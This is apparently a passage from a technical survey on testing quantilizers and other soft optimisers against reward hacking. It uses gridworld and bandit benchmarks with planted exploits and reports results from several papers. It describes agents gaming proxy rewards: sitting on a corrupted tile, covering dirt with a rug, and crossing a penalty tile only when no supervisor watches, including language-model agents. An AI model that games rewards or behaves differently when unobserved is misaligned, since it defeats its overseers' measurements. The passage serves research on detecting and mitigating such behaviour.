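Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $q^* = \sqrt{22p(1-p) + p^2}$, which is roughly $\sqrt{22p}$ when exploits are rare. Making exploits a hundred times rarer thus lowers the best $q$ only about tenfold. The quantilizer earns less than the imitator once $q$ falls below the square of $q^*$, about 0.022 here. Other values of $p$ give quite different pictures:

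| $p$ | Imitator's true reward | Best $q$ | True reward at best $q$ | Quantilizer beats imitator when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | as small as possible | approaches 1 | $q$ is below 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.047 | 0.95 | $q$ is between 0.0022 and 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.85 | $q$ is between 0.022 and 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.54 | $q$ is between 0.22 and 1 |
| 0.3 | −2.65 | 1 | −2.65 | never |

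Imitation becomes the best choice once $p$ reaches 1/21, or about 5 per cent. At $p = 0.3$ even the imitator's true reward is −2.65, and halving $q$ to 0.5 lowers it to −5.66. Such an environment can confirm that quantilizing fails with a poor base distribution, which is worth doing once, but it cannot show a benefit from quantilizing.

The case $p = 0$ is more misleading because every reduction in $q$ improves the quantilizer's score. An experimenter would therefore choose a $q$ of 0.001 or less, which gives −10 once one base action in a thousand is an exploit. The experimenter may also attribute the wide gap between the quantilizer and a maximiser to quantilizing, although an imitator would have avoided the exploit just as well.

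To find the peak, the experimenter has to try several values of $q$ on both sides of it, with enough runs to detect rare exploits. At $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.15$, the quantilizer picks an exploit about once in 150 runs, so an experiment with 100 runs has an even chance of seeing none. The measured true reward would then be about 0.93 instead of 0.85.

### Sources of base distributions

A designer who writes the base distribution by hand can set $p$ directly by drawing an exploit with probability $p$ and honest behaviour otherwise. With any other source, the designer has to estimate $p$, and each source introduces its own errors.

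Random behaviour is the easiest source of a base distribution. The quantilizing agent of Everitt and colleagues explores until it has seen every state, picks one uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. They assume high rewards are common enough that at least a share $1 - \delta$ of the states reaches this threshold. If a share $f$ of all states is corrupt, the agent settles on a corrupt one with probability at most $f/(1-\delta)$, which is the bound $p/q$ with $p = f$ and $q = 1 - \delta$. Setting $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{f}$ gives the best guarantee, an average true reward of at least $(1-\sqrt{f})^2$. With one corrupt state in a thousand, the agent loses on average at most about 0.06 per step, out of a maximum reward of 1.

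High rewards are usually rarer in harder tasks. A humanoid robot that receives random motor commands mostly twitches on the floor. If one random policy in a billion makes coffee, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of around a billionth to be useful, and at that $q$ it is safe only if exploits are much rarer than one in a billion. When the base distribution is random behaviour, then, a small $p$ is not enough to make a quantilizer both useful and safe, because exploits must also be rare compared with good behaviour.

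A uniform distribution also depends on whether the designer defines it over actions or over states. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, while every other action leads to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With a hundred actions, an agent that randomises over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. Their quantilizing agent randomises over the two states, so it ends up in the corrupt state half the time.

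Human demonstrations contain far more useful behaviour, but people may use the exploit rarely or never, and a modest number of demonstrations cannot show which. A thousand demonstrations without an exploit are compatible with a $p$ as high as about 0.003 (at 95 per cent confidence). At that frequency, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would pick an exploit 30 per cent of the time.

According to Carey, one source of error in experiments is that the agent has only samples from the base distribution. Suppose the exploit has probability $p = 0.001$, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ keeps the top ten of a thousand demonstrations. In 37 per cent of such datasets, no demonstration contains the exploit, so the agent never learns it. Another 37 per cent contain exactly one exploit, which the agent picks a tenth of the time, and the rest contain two or more. Averaged over datasets, the agent still picks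 an exploit 10 per cent of the time, as the formula predicts, but a benchmark with a single dataset may give any of these results. It is safer to collect several datasets, or to plant a known number of exploits in each.

A quantilizer needs a model of the demonstrators to act in situations they never encountered. *Behavioural cloning* builds this model by training a network to predict the demonstrator's next action. Carey points out that a quantilizer trained this way only approximates the base distribution in the definition, but the $1/q$ guarantee covers the exact distribution.

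Cloning a human's behaviour can lose what was good about it. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a hypothetical case in which a human and a program can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the program cannot use the human's method. If the program learns to imitate the human, its imitation will usually fill in the puzzle wrongly, so a quantilizer with this base distribution is unlikely to solve it either. Lowering $q$ far enough to reach the rare correct solutions would also let in any equally rare exploits.

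A clone can also add bad behaviour that the demonstrators would never show. As Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, a careful imitator in a new situation doesn't have enough information to rule such actions out, so it gives them some probability. In their simplest example, a trusted policy never takes a certain action, but its imitator takes it with a tiny probability. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the trusted policy. So $p$ can be zero among the demonstrators but positive in the clone, and a quantilizer multiplies the clone's $p$.

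Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrations and gives more weight to shorter programs. One such explanation is that people will behave as before until some event that has never happened, and then pursue as much reward as possible. No past demonstration can count against it. Its weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the explanation it modifies, where $\Delta$ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the search for a high-scoring policy. More demonstrations help only by including the simple events, so that the events that have never happened take more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens more slowly than any computable rate.

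The theorem is about agents with a KL penalty, but the same weight matters for a quantilizer. After such an event, the imitator's $p$ could be around $2^{-\Delta}$ however well the demonstrators behaved, and a $q$ of that size would no longer give protection. Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent with a KL penalty towards Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent exploited the model's tendency to leave some probability on simple behaviour, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though nobody can yet compute it exactly. To expose this kind of failure, a test should include situations missing from the demonstrations, and the experimenter should measure $p$ there by sampling the clone.

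A pretrained language model provides a base distribution without new demonstrations. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn suggests prompting such a model to describe how a good person would accomplish a task, drawing many answers and keeping the best. The model may instead write as someone who only thinks of themselves as good. As $q$ shrinks, the answers may come from more capable and unusual characters, and eventually perhaps from a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. Prompting for an extremely capable person carries a similar risk even at $q = 1$. Since $p$ depends on both the model and the prompt, changing the prompt means measuring $p$ again.

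Jermyn also doubts that quantilizing is a good use of computing power. Selecting the best of $1/q$ answers yields $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of optimisation, so ten bits take about a thousand samples, and a developer might do better to use that computing power on a larger model. One reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that are not generative models, and that developers could avoid the repeated sampling by training a second model on the selected answers. This would save much of the computation, but the second model is a clone and has a clone's errors.

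### Tasks with many steps

So far, each action has been a single choice. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly, which can happen when an agent quantilizes each move separately. Suppose an exploit takes five particular moves in a row, each with a base probability of 0.1, so the base distribution produces it once in 100,000 runs. If the agent quantilizes each move with $q = 0.1$, and the exploit's next move always has the highest proxy reward, the agent makes all five moves every time. A quantilizer that ranked whole policies at the same $q$ would carry out the exploit at most once in 10,000 runs.

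The caps on each step multiply, so a sequence of $T$ steps can become up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely as under the base distribution. To keep the total factor at 10 over 100 steps, the agent would need a $q$ of about 0.977 at each step, and it would hardly optimise at all. A test with single choices cannot reveal this problem, so the designer needs exploits that consist of several steps, each ordinary on its own.

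Sampling whole policies avoids the compounding, but it can fail if many policies exploit the same flaw. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment with one corrupt state and many ways to reach and leave it. Nearly all the high-scoring policies may get their reward from that state, so an agent that picks one of them at random would probably use the same exploit, whichever way it reaches the state.

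The remedy is to ensure that the candidate policies draw their reward from different states. If a policy spends a share $d(s)$ of its time in state $s$ in the long run, and the observed reward there is $\hat R(s)$, the state contributes $d(s)\hat R(s)$ to the policy's average reward. A set of $n$ states *supports* the policy at level $\delta$ if each contributes at least $\delta/n$, so that together they contribute at least $\delta$. For example, if a policy splits its time equally among four states with observed rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, the two rewarding states contribute a quarter each and support it at level 0.5.

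The agent then works as follows:

1. It estimates the value of every stationary policy (one whose choices depend only on the current state) and how much each state contributes.
2. It looks for sets of states that do not overlap, each supporting some policy at level $\delta$, and chooses the collection that covers the most states.
3. It picks one of the covered states uniformly at random.
4. It follows the policy that this state's set supports.

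Because the sets do not overlap, one corrupt state can affect only one candidate. A policy that draws on many states also gets a higher probability, because a single corrupt state affects it less. If at most $m$ states are corrupt and the sets cover $N$ states, the average true reward is at least $\delta(1 - m/N)$.

This guarantee can be very weak. An agent that must travel between rewarding states spends only a little time in each, so each contributes little. If a policy loops through twenty states, one with a reward of 1 and the rest with 0, the rewarding state supports the policy only up to a level of 0.05. Everitt and colleagues offer the construction for theoretical purposes only, since the number of policies to evaluate is enormous. A benchmark designer can still use the idea by checking whether the best-scoring policies in the base distribution all depend on the same few states.

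*Quantilal control*, a method from the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, instead limits how much more often the agent visits each state than the base policy does. It applies to Markov decision processes with finitely many states. Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of time, with later steps discounted, that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and let $\sigma$ be the base policy. Any state may carry a hidden penalty of zero or more, and the designer assumes only that the base policy's average penalty is at most $\eta$. In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state whose share of time the new policy has multiplied most. The agent therefore chooses the policy that maximises

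$$\sum_s Z_\pi(s)R(s) \;-\; \eta\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)},$$

where $R(s)$ is the proxy reward, and it may not enter states that the base policy never visits. The largest ratio plays the part of $1/q$, and $\eta$ that of the demonstrators' average hidden loss.

Suppose a boat can move freely between a racecourse, where it earns 0.5 points a step, and a lagoon, where it earns 1 point a step. The base policy spends 1 per cent of its time in the lagoon. An agent that always circles in the lagoon earns 0.495 points a step more than the base policy, but it spends 100 times as much of its time there, which raises the worst-case penalty from $\eta$ to $100\eta$. Circling is therefore worthwhile only if $\eta$ is below 0.005. Above that, the agent spends 1 per cent of its time in the lagoon, as the base policy does.

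Kosoy shows in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* that linear programming can find a quantilal policy exactly, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The variables are the fractions of time the agent spends on each state-action pair, and the constraints keep these fractions consistent with the transition probabilities. Quantilal control is therefore a good reference agent for small test environments, where the designer can compute what a correct quantilizer would do and see how far a trained one falls short.

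The program is much harder to use in large environments because it needs the transition probabilities and an accurate value of $Z_\sigma(s)$ for every state. A small error in the frequency of a rare state can greatly change the ratio. The penalty must also be assigned to individual states, so the program can represent a harm that depends on the order of events only if the state records that order.

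Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar comparison in larger simulators. They penalise the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy visits every state and takes each action there. They estimate this divergence with a neural network trained to tell the policies' behaviour apart. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of visits, whereas quantilal control penalises its maximum, so a large ratio in a state the agent seldom visits adds less to the penalty. The usual alternative penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities at each step. In some of their environments, Laidlaw and colleagues had trouble tuning that penalty to prevent exploits while still letting the agent improve.

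*Scalable Soft Optimization*, Benjamin Kolb's project proposal for the 2025 AI Safety Camp, analyses the shortcut of selecting good *trajectories*, the records of complete runs, and training an agent to imitate them. If the agent fully determines what happens, keeping only runs whose return exceeds a threshold is the same as quantilizing. But in a random environment, a run may pass the threshold through luck, which the agent cannot reproduce by repeating the actions. Kolb notes that the resulting policy can seek risk in some situations and avoid it in others.

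An invented example shows both effects. An agent chooses between a safe move that always returns 8 and a gamble, and the base policy picks each half the time. If the gamble returns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, and the threshold is 9, only winning gambles pass. The agent therefore learns to gamble every time and averages 1 instead of 8. If the gamble instead returns 30 half the time and otherwise nothing, and the threshold is 5, all the safe runs pass but only half the gambles do. The agent then picks the safe move two times in three, even though the gamble returns 15 on average.

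Ranking policies by expected return, as in the original definition, avoids the problem, but Kolb thinks this ranking can't feasibly be broken down into a choice at each step. The proposal instead adapts *soft Q-learning*, an algorithm that already corrects for this kind of luck, by smoothly capping the return at the threshold so that the agent gains little by exceeding it. Kolb expects this to prevent risk-seeking but thinks further adjustments would be ideal. In a benchmark with random dynamics, an agent could earn a low true reward because it gambled rather than because its proxy reward was misspecified. Adding a few gambles on which the proxy and true reward agree would separate the two causes.

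### Very small q and ordinary optimisation

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is just an optimiser with a limited output. Suppose the base distribution consists of random computer programs, so that a strategy that takes $n$ bits to write down has a probability of roughly $2^{-n}$. The best $n$-bit strategy is then likely enough that a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-n}$ keeps only strategies at least as good. Conversely, an optimiser that can output about $n$ bits can use them to pick from a long pseudo-random list of strategies, about one in $2^n of which belongs to the quantilizer's top fraction. Apart from a fixed number of extra bits, the two do equally well at any goal. The critics conclude that if limiting an AI's output is not enough to make it safe, quantilizing is not enough either.

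The equivalence holds, but how worrying it is depends on the base distribution. Among random programs, a ruthless strategy with a short description is more common than a careful one with a long description, so a $q$ small enough to find the careful strategy gives no protection against the ruthless one. If the base distribution is a good imitation of people, an optimiser with $n$ bits only chooses among $2^n$ samples of human behaviour. For example, with seven bits and $p = 0.001$, an optimiser that picks the highest-scoring of 128 samples chooses an exploit 12.0 per cent of the time, and a quantilizer with $q = 1/128$ does so 12.8 per cent. The two are about equally safe, and both are far safer than a maximiser that can take any action. An experimenter can check how much the base distribution contributes by running the same $q$ on random behaviour and on human demonstrations.

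A quantilizer might also maximise indirectly, by delegating its task to a maximiser. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if delegating is bizarre under the base distribution. That is true only to the extent that $p/q$ is small, where $p$ now includes every act of delegation. In a test with software tools, $p$ may be substantial because people often run optimising programs. The designer should therefore count the optimising programs in the demonstrations that could find the exploit.

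## Gridworlds and bandits with a planted exploit

Designers can control the frequency of an exploit most easily in a *gridworld*, a small board on which the agent moves from tile to tile. They set the proxy and true reward of every tile, so nobody has to estimate the true reward afterwards or argue over whether a behaviour was an exploit. Everitt and colleagues used such a board to compare their quantilizing agent with two ordinary learners.

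### A board with one corrupted tile

The board has 25 tiles. One is corrupted and shows the agent a reward of 1, although its true reward is 0. One, two or four goal tiles have a shown and true reward of 0.9, each empty tile is worth 0.1, and walking into a wall earns nothing. At each step the agent moves in one of four directions or stays put. The board never resets, so the agent can stay on one tile indefinitely.

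Both ordinary agents use *Q-learning*, which learns a value for each action in each state. This value is the total reward the agent can expect after taking the action, with later rewards discounted. The *epsilon-greedy* agent acts at random one time in ten and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. The *softmax* agent always chooses at random, but gives actions with higher values a higher probability. The quantilizing agent, described earlier, settles on a random tile among those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps.

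| Agent | 1 goal: observed | 1 goal: true | 2 goals: observed | 2 goals: true | 4 goals: observed | 4 goals: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (epsilon-greedy) | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.921 | 0.031 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning (softmax) | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.671 | 0.074 | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.943 | 0.133 | 0.931 | 0.621 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
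| Quantilizing, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.944 | 0.504 | 0.915 | 0.765 |
| *Even choice of goal and corrupted tiles* | 0.950 | 0.450 | 0.933 | 0.600 | 0.920 | 0.720 |
| *Even choice of all 25 tiles* | 0.168 | 0.128 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.264 | 0.224 |

The rows in italics are calculations, and the last one gives the imitator's reward when the base distribution is a random tile. The epsilon-greedy agent stood on the corrupted tile almost all the time. Its observed reward was close to that of most quantilizing agents, so an experimenter who recorded only this proxy would have seen little difference. But with two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agents earned at least sixteen times as much true reward. Their results varied widely from run to run, because an agent that settles on a single tile gets either nearly the full reward or almost none.

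The quantilizing agents came close to the calculated values of 0.60 with two goal tiles and 0.72 with four, but fell well short of 0.45 with one. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so by definition they select the same two tiles, and the agent should end up on the single goal tile in about half its runs. True rewards of 0.049 and 0.133 correspond to about 5 and 15 runs in 100, which is too far below half to be explained by chance.

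Everitt and colleagues note that the best $\delta$ varied with the number of goal tiles, but they don't explain why $\delta$ mattered at all. Perhaps the program departed from the definition, or the agent didn't always reach the tile it had picked. The observed reward of 0.838 at $\delta = 0.2$ suggests the second explanation, since an agent that stays on either of the two tiles earns at least 0.9.

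The experiment is good evidence that an agent can match a maximiser's proxy reward and still earn far more true reward. It offers no help in choosing $q$, because the three thresholds were meant to select the same tiles. A small change to the board would fix this. Suppose the 24 honest tiles are worth 0.04, 0.08, and so on up to 0.96, and the corrupted tile is as before. A quantilizer that keeps only the best-looking tiles then earns:

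| Tiles kept | $q$ | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 13 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0 |

On this board, true reward rises and then falls as $q$ shrinks, and a quantilizer that keeps two tiles does no better than the imitator.

### Why ordinary randomness is no substitute

The softmax agent also acts at random, but with one goal tile this gave it almost no protection. It lost a quarter of the proxy reward, and its true reward was only 0.035. Its observed reward implies that it spent about 63 per cent of its time on the corrupted tile, and its true reward is roughly what it would collect from the empty tiles in the remaining time.

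An agent that draws a new random action at every step may leave the corrupted tile by chance, but the most valuable move from the neighbouring tile leads straight back. The quantilizing agent instead chooses one destination at random and keeps to it.

More randomness doesn't solve this. In the example from Everitt and colleagues in which one action leads to an honest state and all the others to a corrupt one, the honest action has the lowest value because its observed reward is slightly below 1. With $n$ actions, softmax therefore gives it a probability of at most $1/n$. An epsilon-greedy agent, which acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$, takes it with probability $\varepsilon/n$. With a hundred actions, neither agent takes the honest action more than 1 per cent of the time at any setting, whereas the quantilizing agent ends up in the honest state half the time. A benchmark should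 therefore include a softmax or epsilon-greedy agent. If that agent does as well as the quantilizer, any kind of randomness helps in that environment.

### The AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) made hidden true rewards part of a public benchmark. It contains nine environments, and DeepMind (2017), which released them, explained that each has a *performance function*, a true reward that measures whether the agent achieved its objective safely. In some of the nine it is identical to the visible reward and the difficulty lies elsewhere. The two differ in these four, among others:

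- *Boat race*: the agent earns reward on directional tiles around a small track, and can collect it by dithering instead of completing laps.
- *Tomato watering*: the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered. Stepping on a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato.
- *Absent supervisor*: the short path to the goal crosses a punishment tile. The reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the performance function always does.
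- *Side effects*: a box blocks the way, and pushing it into a corner is irreversible. Only the performance function counts this as a loss.

Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, found the exploit in all four. Both needed a lot of tuning before they maximised even the visible reward, so a poorly tuned learner might have looked safe.

The benchmark has no base distribution, so anyone testing a quantilizer in it has to supply one. Random movement is a poor choice because the boards are so small that a wandering agent soon steps on the bucket. Demonstrations with a known share of exploits would work better.

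*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses text versions of five of these worlds to test language-model agents. In its version of the absent-supervisor task, the short path earns 47 points of visible reward and 17 of true reward when nobody is watching. The agents are told the layout and the rules of movement, but not what makes an action dangerous. However, the danger signals in the title carry some information about the true reward, so the set-up tests how well agents learn from warnings. A test of quantilizing would have to leave the signals out.

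In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), agents averaged 25.8 points of observed reward and 12.3 of hidden reward in the absent-supervisor task. If the penalty for crossing the tile is 30 points, as in the other text version, this gap implies that they crossed it unsupervised in about 45 per cent of runs. In the box-pushing task, they averaged 32.3 points of observed reward and 22.8 of hidden reward, with a gap of 9 to 10 points in each of five sets of runs. So language model agents also use the old exploits, though they are a quite different kind of agent.

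### Paired worlds with and without the exploit

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses four gridworlds, each with a *Safe* version that has no exploit and a *Full* version that has one. Two are the absent-supervisor and tomato tasks. In the third, Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should deliver diamonds and not rocks, but a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. In the fourth, Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives a spurious 5 points whenever the agent presses it.

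Their method trains an agent in the Safe version and then guards it against bad lessons in the Full one. It works as follows:

1. The agent learns to predict rewards and the long-run value of actions in the Safe version.
2. In the Full version, an observed reward that differs from the prediction by at least 0.05 triggers a check.
3. The program makes two copies of the agent and trains both for 5,000 further updates, one with the new experience and one without it.
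4. It scores the behaviour of both copies with the reward and value estimates the agent held before the check.
5. If the copy with the new experience scores lower, the program discards the experience and resets the environment.

In Box Moving, for instance, when the agent first collects the spurious 5 points, the copy that learns from this starts pushing the box down. Pushing the box down has a low value under the old estimates, so the agent never learns to do it.

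Opryshko and colleagues compared this agent with an ordinary learner, an *Oracle* trained on the true reward, and a *Frozen* policy that stopped learning after the Safe version, using ten random seeds for each. The ordinary learner adopted the exploit in every gridworld, while the guarded agent did about as well as the Oracle, both there and in three simulated-robot tasks with spurious bonuses. In the robot tasks, random movement rarely triggers the bonus, so it can replace the Safe version as a source of clean data.

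In the tomato task, the method worked only when the scoring used a world model that the bucket could not fool, which amounts to telling the agent what is really there. In the absent-supervisor task, raising the number of supervisors from one to ten made the checks less reliable, although the change was purely visual. The method also cannot catch a flaw that the clean data already contain. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, where an agent that has learned to value boosts will not treat collecting more of them as a problem.

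The worlds are useful regardless of the method's merits. The Oracle shows how much true reward is attainable. Like an imitator, the Frozen policy shows how much trusted behaviour earns by itself. Box Moving also has a third version, in which the 5 points lie at the top and do not interfere with the task. The guarded agent accepted every experience there and learned the best policy, so it was not simply rejecting high rewards. To test a quantilizer, the designer would have to add demonstrations of the exploit, because the Safe version supplies few or none.

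Opryshko and colleagues also asked whether staying close to a safe policy could have done the same job. They took the Frozen, Oracle and exploiting policies in each world and scored each by its observed return minus $\lambda$ times its divergence from Frozen. If $J$ is a policy's observed return and $D$ its divergence, the Oracle ranks above both others when

$$\frac{J_{\text{exploit}} - J_{\text{Oracle}}}{D_{\text{exploit}} - D_{\text{Oracle}}} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{J_{\text{Oracle}} - J_{\text{Frozen}}}{D_{\text{Oracle}}},$$

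provided the exploiting policy is further from Frozen than the Oracle is. Such a $\lambda$ need not exist. In an invented case, let the returns of Frozen, Oracle and exploit be 5, 7 and 12, and let the last two have divergences of 2 and 4. Then $\lambda$ would have to be above 2.5 and below 1. The percentages below show how many of the ten seeds had a workable $\lambda$, for two ways of turning the learned values into a policy.

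| World | Softmax, either divergence | Epsilon-greedy, chi-squared (square root) | Epsilon-greedy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is a serious problem for agents that optimise within a limited distance of known behaviour. If the good policy is about as unusual as the exploit, a limit on unusual behaviour must exclude both or admit both. A quantilizer uses a different limit, but it has the same problem when the best honest behaviour is as rare in the base distribution as the exploit. The comparison is harsh, though, in that it considers only three fixed policies. An agent that optimised the penalised reward might have found another policy that improved on Frozen without using the exploit.

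### A cleaning robot that can hide the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a 25-tile room with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can vacuum up a patch and carry it to the bin, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the tiles without visible dirt, excluding the bin's tile. This count starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is the number of patches delivered to the bin.

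Before training anything, Osei ran two scripted policies on 20 random layouts for 40 steps each. The exploiter, which covered all the dirt, finished with a proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0. The honest policy, which always took dirt to the bin, finished with a proxy reward of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6. A check like this is a quick way to confirm that a benchmark contains the exploit its designer meant to plant. Osei then trained a neural-network version of Q-learning on the proxy, with some extra guidance towards the dirt, and it found the exploit. Its final policy scored 23 on the proxy, covered two patches and delivered none.

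Because the scores of 24.0 and 23.9 are nearly tied, a quantilizer's true reward hardly changes as $q$ shrinks. Suppose one demonstration in ten comes from the exploiter and the rest from the honest policy. Almost all of them share the top score, so a quantilizer that breaks ties at random picks the exploit about one time in ten at nearly any $q$. The room still shows that the reward is misspecified. A designer could make $q$ matter more by adding up the sensor reading over all 40 steps. The exploiter would then score higher, because it clears the sensor's view without walking to the bin.

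Osei's remedy subtracts 2 points from the training reward for each patch the agent covers and for any dirt it is still carrying at the end. Call the number of such events the *cost*. Every patch that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or picked up and kept, so for every run

$$\text{gain in proxy reward} = \text{true reward} + \text{cost}.$$

Subtracting the cost once would turn the proxy into the true reward, and subtracting it twice leaves the true reward minus the cost. The penalty therefore gives the agent the information that a test of quantilizers must hide. The agent also learned from honest demonstrations, which made up half of each training batch.

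The corrected agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. Osei's totals imply that it finished still holding one more patch, although the text says that it abandoned none. These figures come from one final run of each agent on a single layout, so they illustrate the remedy but don't measure its reliability. The equation is more useful to benchmark designers than the remedy, because they can use it to count every exploit from the logs.

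### Agents that aim at a target

Quantilizers and maximisers both prefer more proxy reward to less. An *aspiration-based* agent instead tries to make its average proxy reward equal a target. Researchers have adapted Q-learning for such agents and tried it in *bandits*, tasks in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs.

The simplest version sets a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent mixes its actions so that their expected value lies a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the worst action to the best. In a plain bandit, where choices don't affect later options, the average return lies the same fraction of the way from the lowest possible to the highest, but in other tasks it may not. Suppose the agent reaches a rewarding state with probability $\lambda$ and earns $20\lambda$ on average once there. Its average return is $20\lambda^2$, so $\lambda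 = 0.5$ gives 5 rather than 10, which is half the maximum. A designer who sets $\lambda$ therefore cannot tell in advance how close the agent will come to maximising.

Alternatively, the agent can start with a target for the whole run and subtract each reward as it arrives. The agent can miss the target if an early reward is too large. Suppose the target is 10 and the first step gives a reward of 15 or 1 with equal probability. After a 1, the agent can aim for 9 more, but after a 15 it may have no way to lose 5, in which case its average return is 12.5. A more careful version rescales the target at each step to keep it between the worst and best returns still available. This works in theory, but it needs accurate estimates of those returns, whereas ordinary Q-learning only has to rank the actions correctly.

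In early experiments, aspiration-based agents showed promise in bandits but fell short in harder settings, including a gridworld where the agent only has to cross an empty room. The experiments measured how closely the agents hit their targets, but not a hidden true reward, which can be low even when an agent hits its target. On Everitt and colleagues' board, an agent with a target of 0.9 per step could stay on a goal tile and earn a true reward of 0.9 per step. It could also average 0.9 on the proxy by spending eight steps in nine on the corrupted tile and the ninth on an empty one, but its true reward would then be about 0.01 per step. An aspiration-based agent needs another rule for choosing between the two, and a test should include targets that both honest behaviour and exploits can meet.

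### Bounded and diminishing objectives

One can also build the limit into the reward. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) extends the AI Safety Gridworlds code with tasks where more is not always better. Under *homeostasis*, the agent loses points for eating too much or too little. Other tasks have food that regrows only if the agent leaves some, gold and silver to collect in balance, or a single food tile for two agents to share. The table gives average scores on boards whose layout changed from run to run. The learner is a *DQN*, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and its score is the best from three network designs.

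| Task | Random agent | DQN | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food homeostasis | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Sustainable food | 9.04 | 1.91 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Shared food | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The DQN was nearly perfect when more food was always better and no better than random once eating too much carried a penalty. This may not be over-optimisation, because the agent's reward in these tasks is the full score by default. An agent that overeats therefore does badly on its own reward, and better learning would fix the problem. Pihlakas writes that specification gaming should not be possible in these environments, because the score combines several objectives and extra units of each bring diminishing returns. That is too strong as a general claim about such scores, since a faulty sensor could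 misreport several objectives as easily as one. But as long as the agent's reward is the full score, the tasks provide little evidence about misspecification.

A small change could make these environments more informative. They record each part of the score separately, so a designer could give the agent only the points for eating and keep the penalty for overeating as part of the true reward. True reward would then rise with the first meals and fall with later ones.

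The sustainability results show that incompetence can look like restraint. The random agent scored highest because it was slow to find the food, which gave the food time to spread across the board. A quantilizer with random movement as its base distribution would probably do well there too, and one could easily credit quantilizing for a score that came from moving randomly.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gave language models similar tasks as lists of numbers, without a board. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small models from 2024, each had ten trials of 100 steps per task. Both usually kept a single quantity near its target. With two quantities, they often did well for a while and then pushed one of them far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini began adding 10, 15, 20 and then 25 units to a quantity that was already too high. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the quantity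 was 10,984 above its target.

In another task, the models divided ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. For example, if each goal is worth the square root of its total, an even split of 100 units is worth 14.1, while giving all 100 to one goal is worth 10. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one trial with balanced choices but gave everything to one goal from step 11 on. An explicit hint about balance helped a good deal, though not always.

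Pihlakas and Kuriakose liken this to a runaway optimiser. The comparison is doubtful, because the models could see a correct reward at every step and kept choosing actions that lowered it, whereas a maximiser would have stopped. Their own alternative explanation, that a model begins to copy its recent actions, fits the steady increases of five at least as well. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same research, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta also report that one model once neglected both quantities, which an optimiser of either would not do. A test of over-optimisation should therefore record the proxy reward as well as the true one, because if both fall together, the agent has failed in some other way.

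### The limits of small worlds

An agent can visit every state on a board of 25 tiles, so a quantilizer can rank them all and sample from the exact base distribution. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent facing infinitely many states would have to generalise from those it has seen. They also call their agent extremely inefficient in data, memory and computation. Its success on the small board is therefore no evidence that an approximate quantilizer would give the same protection when a neural network introduces errors into both the ranking and the base distribution.

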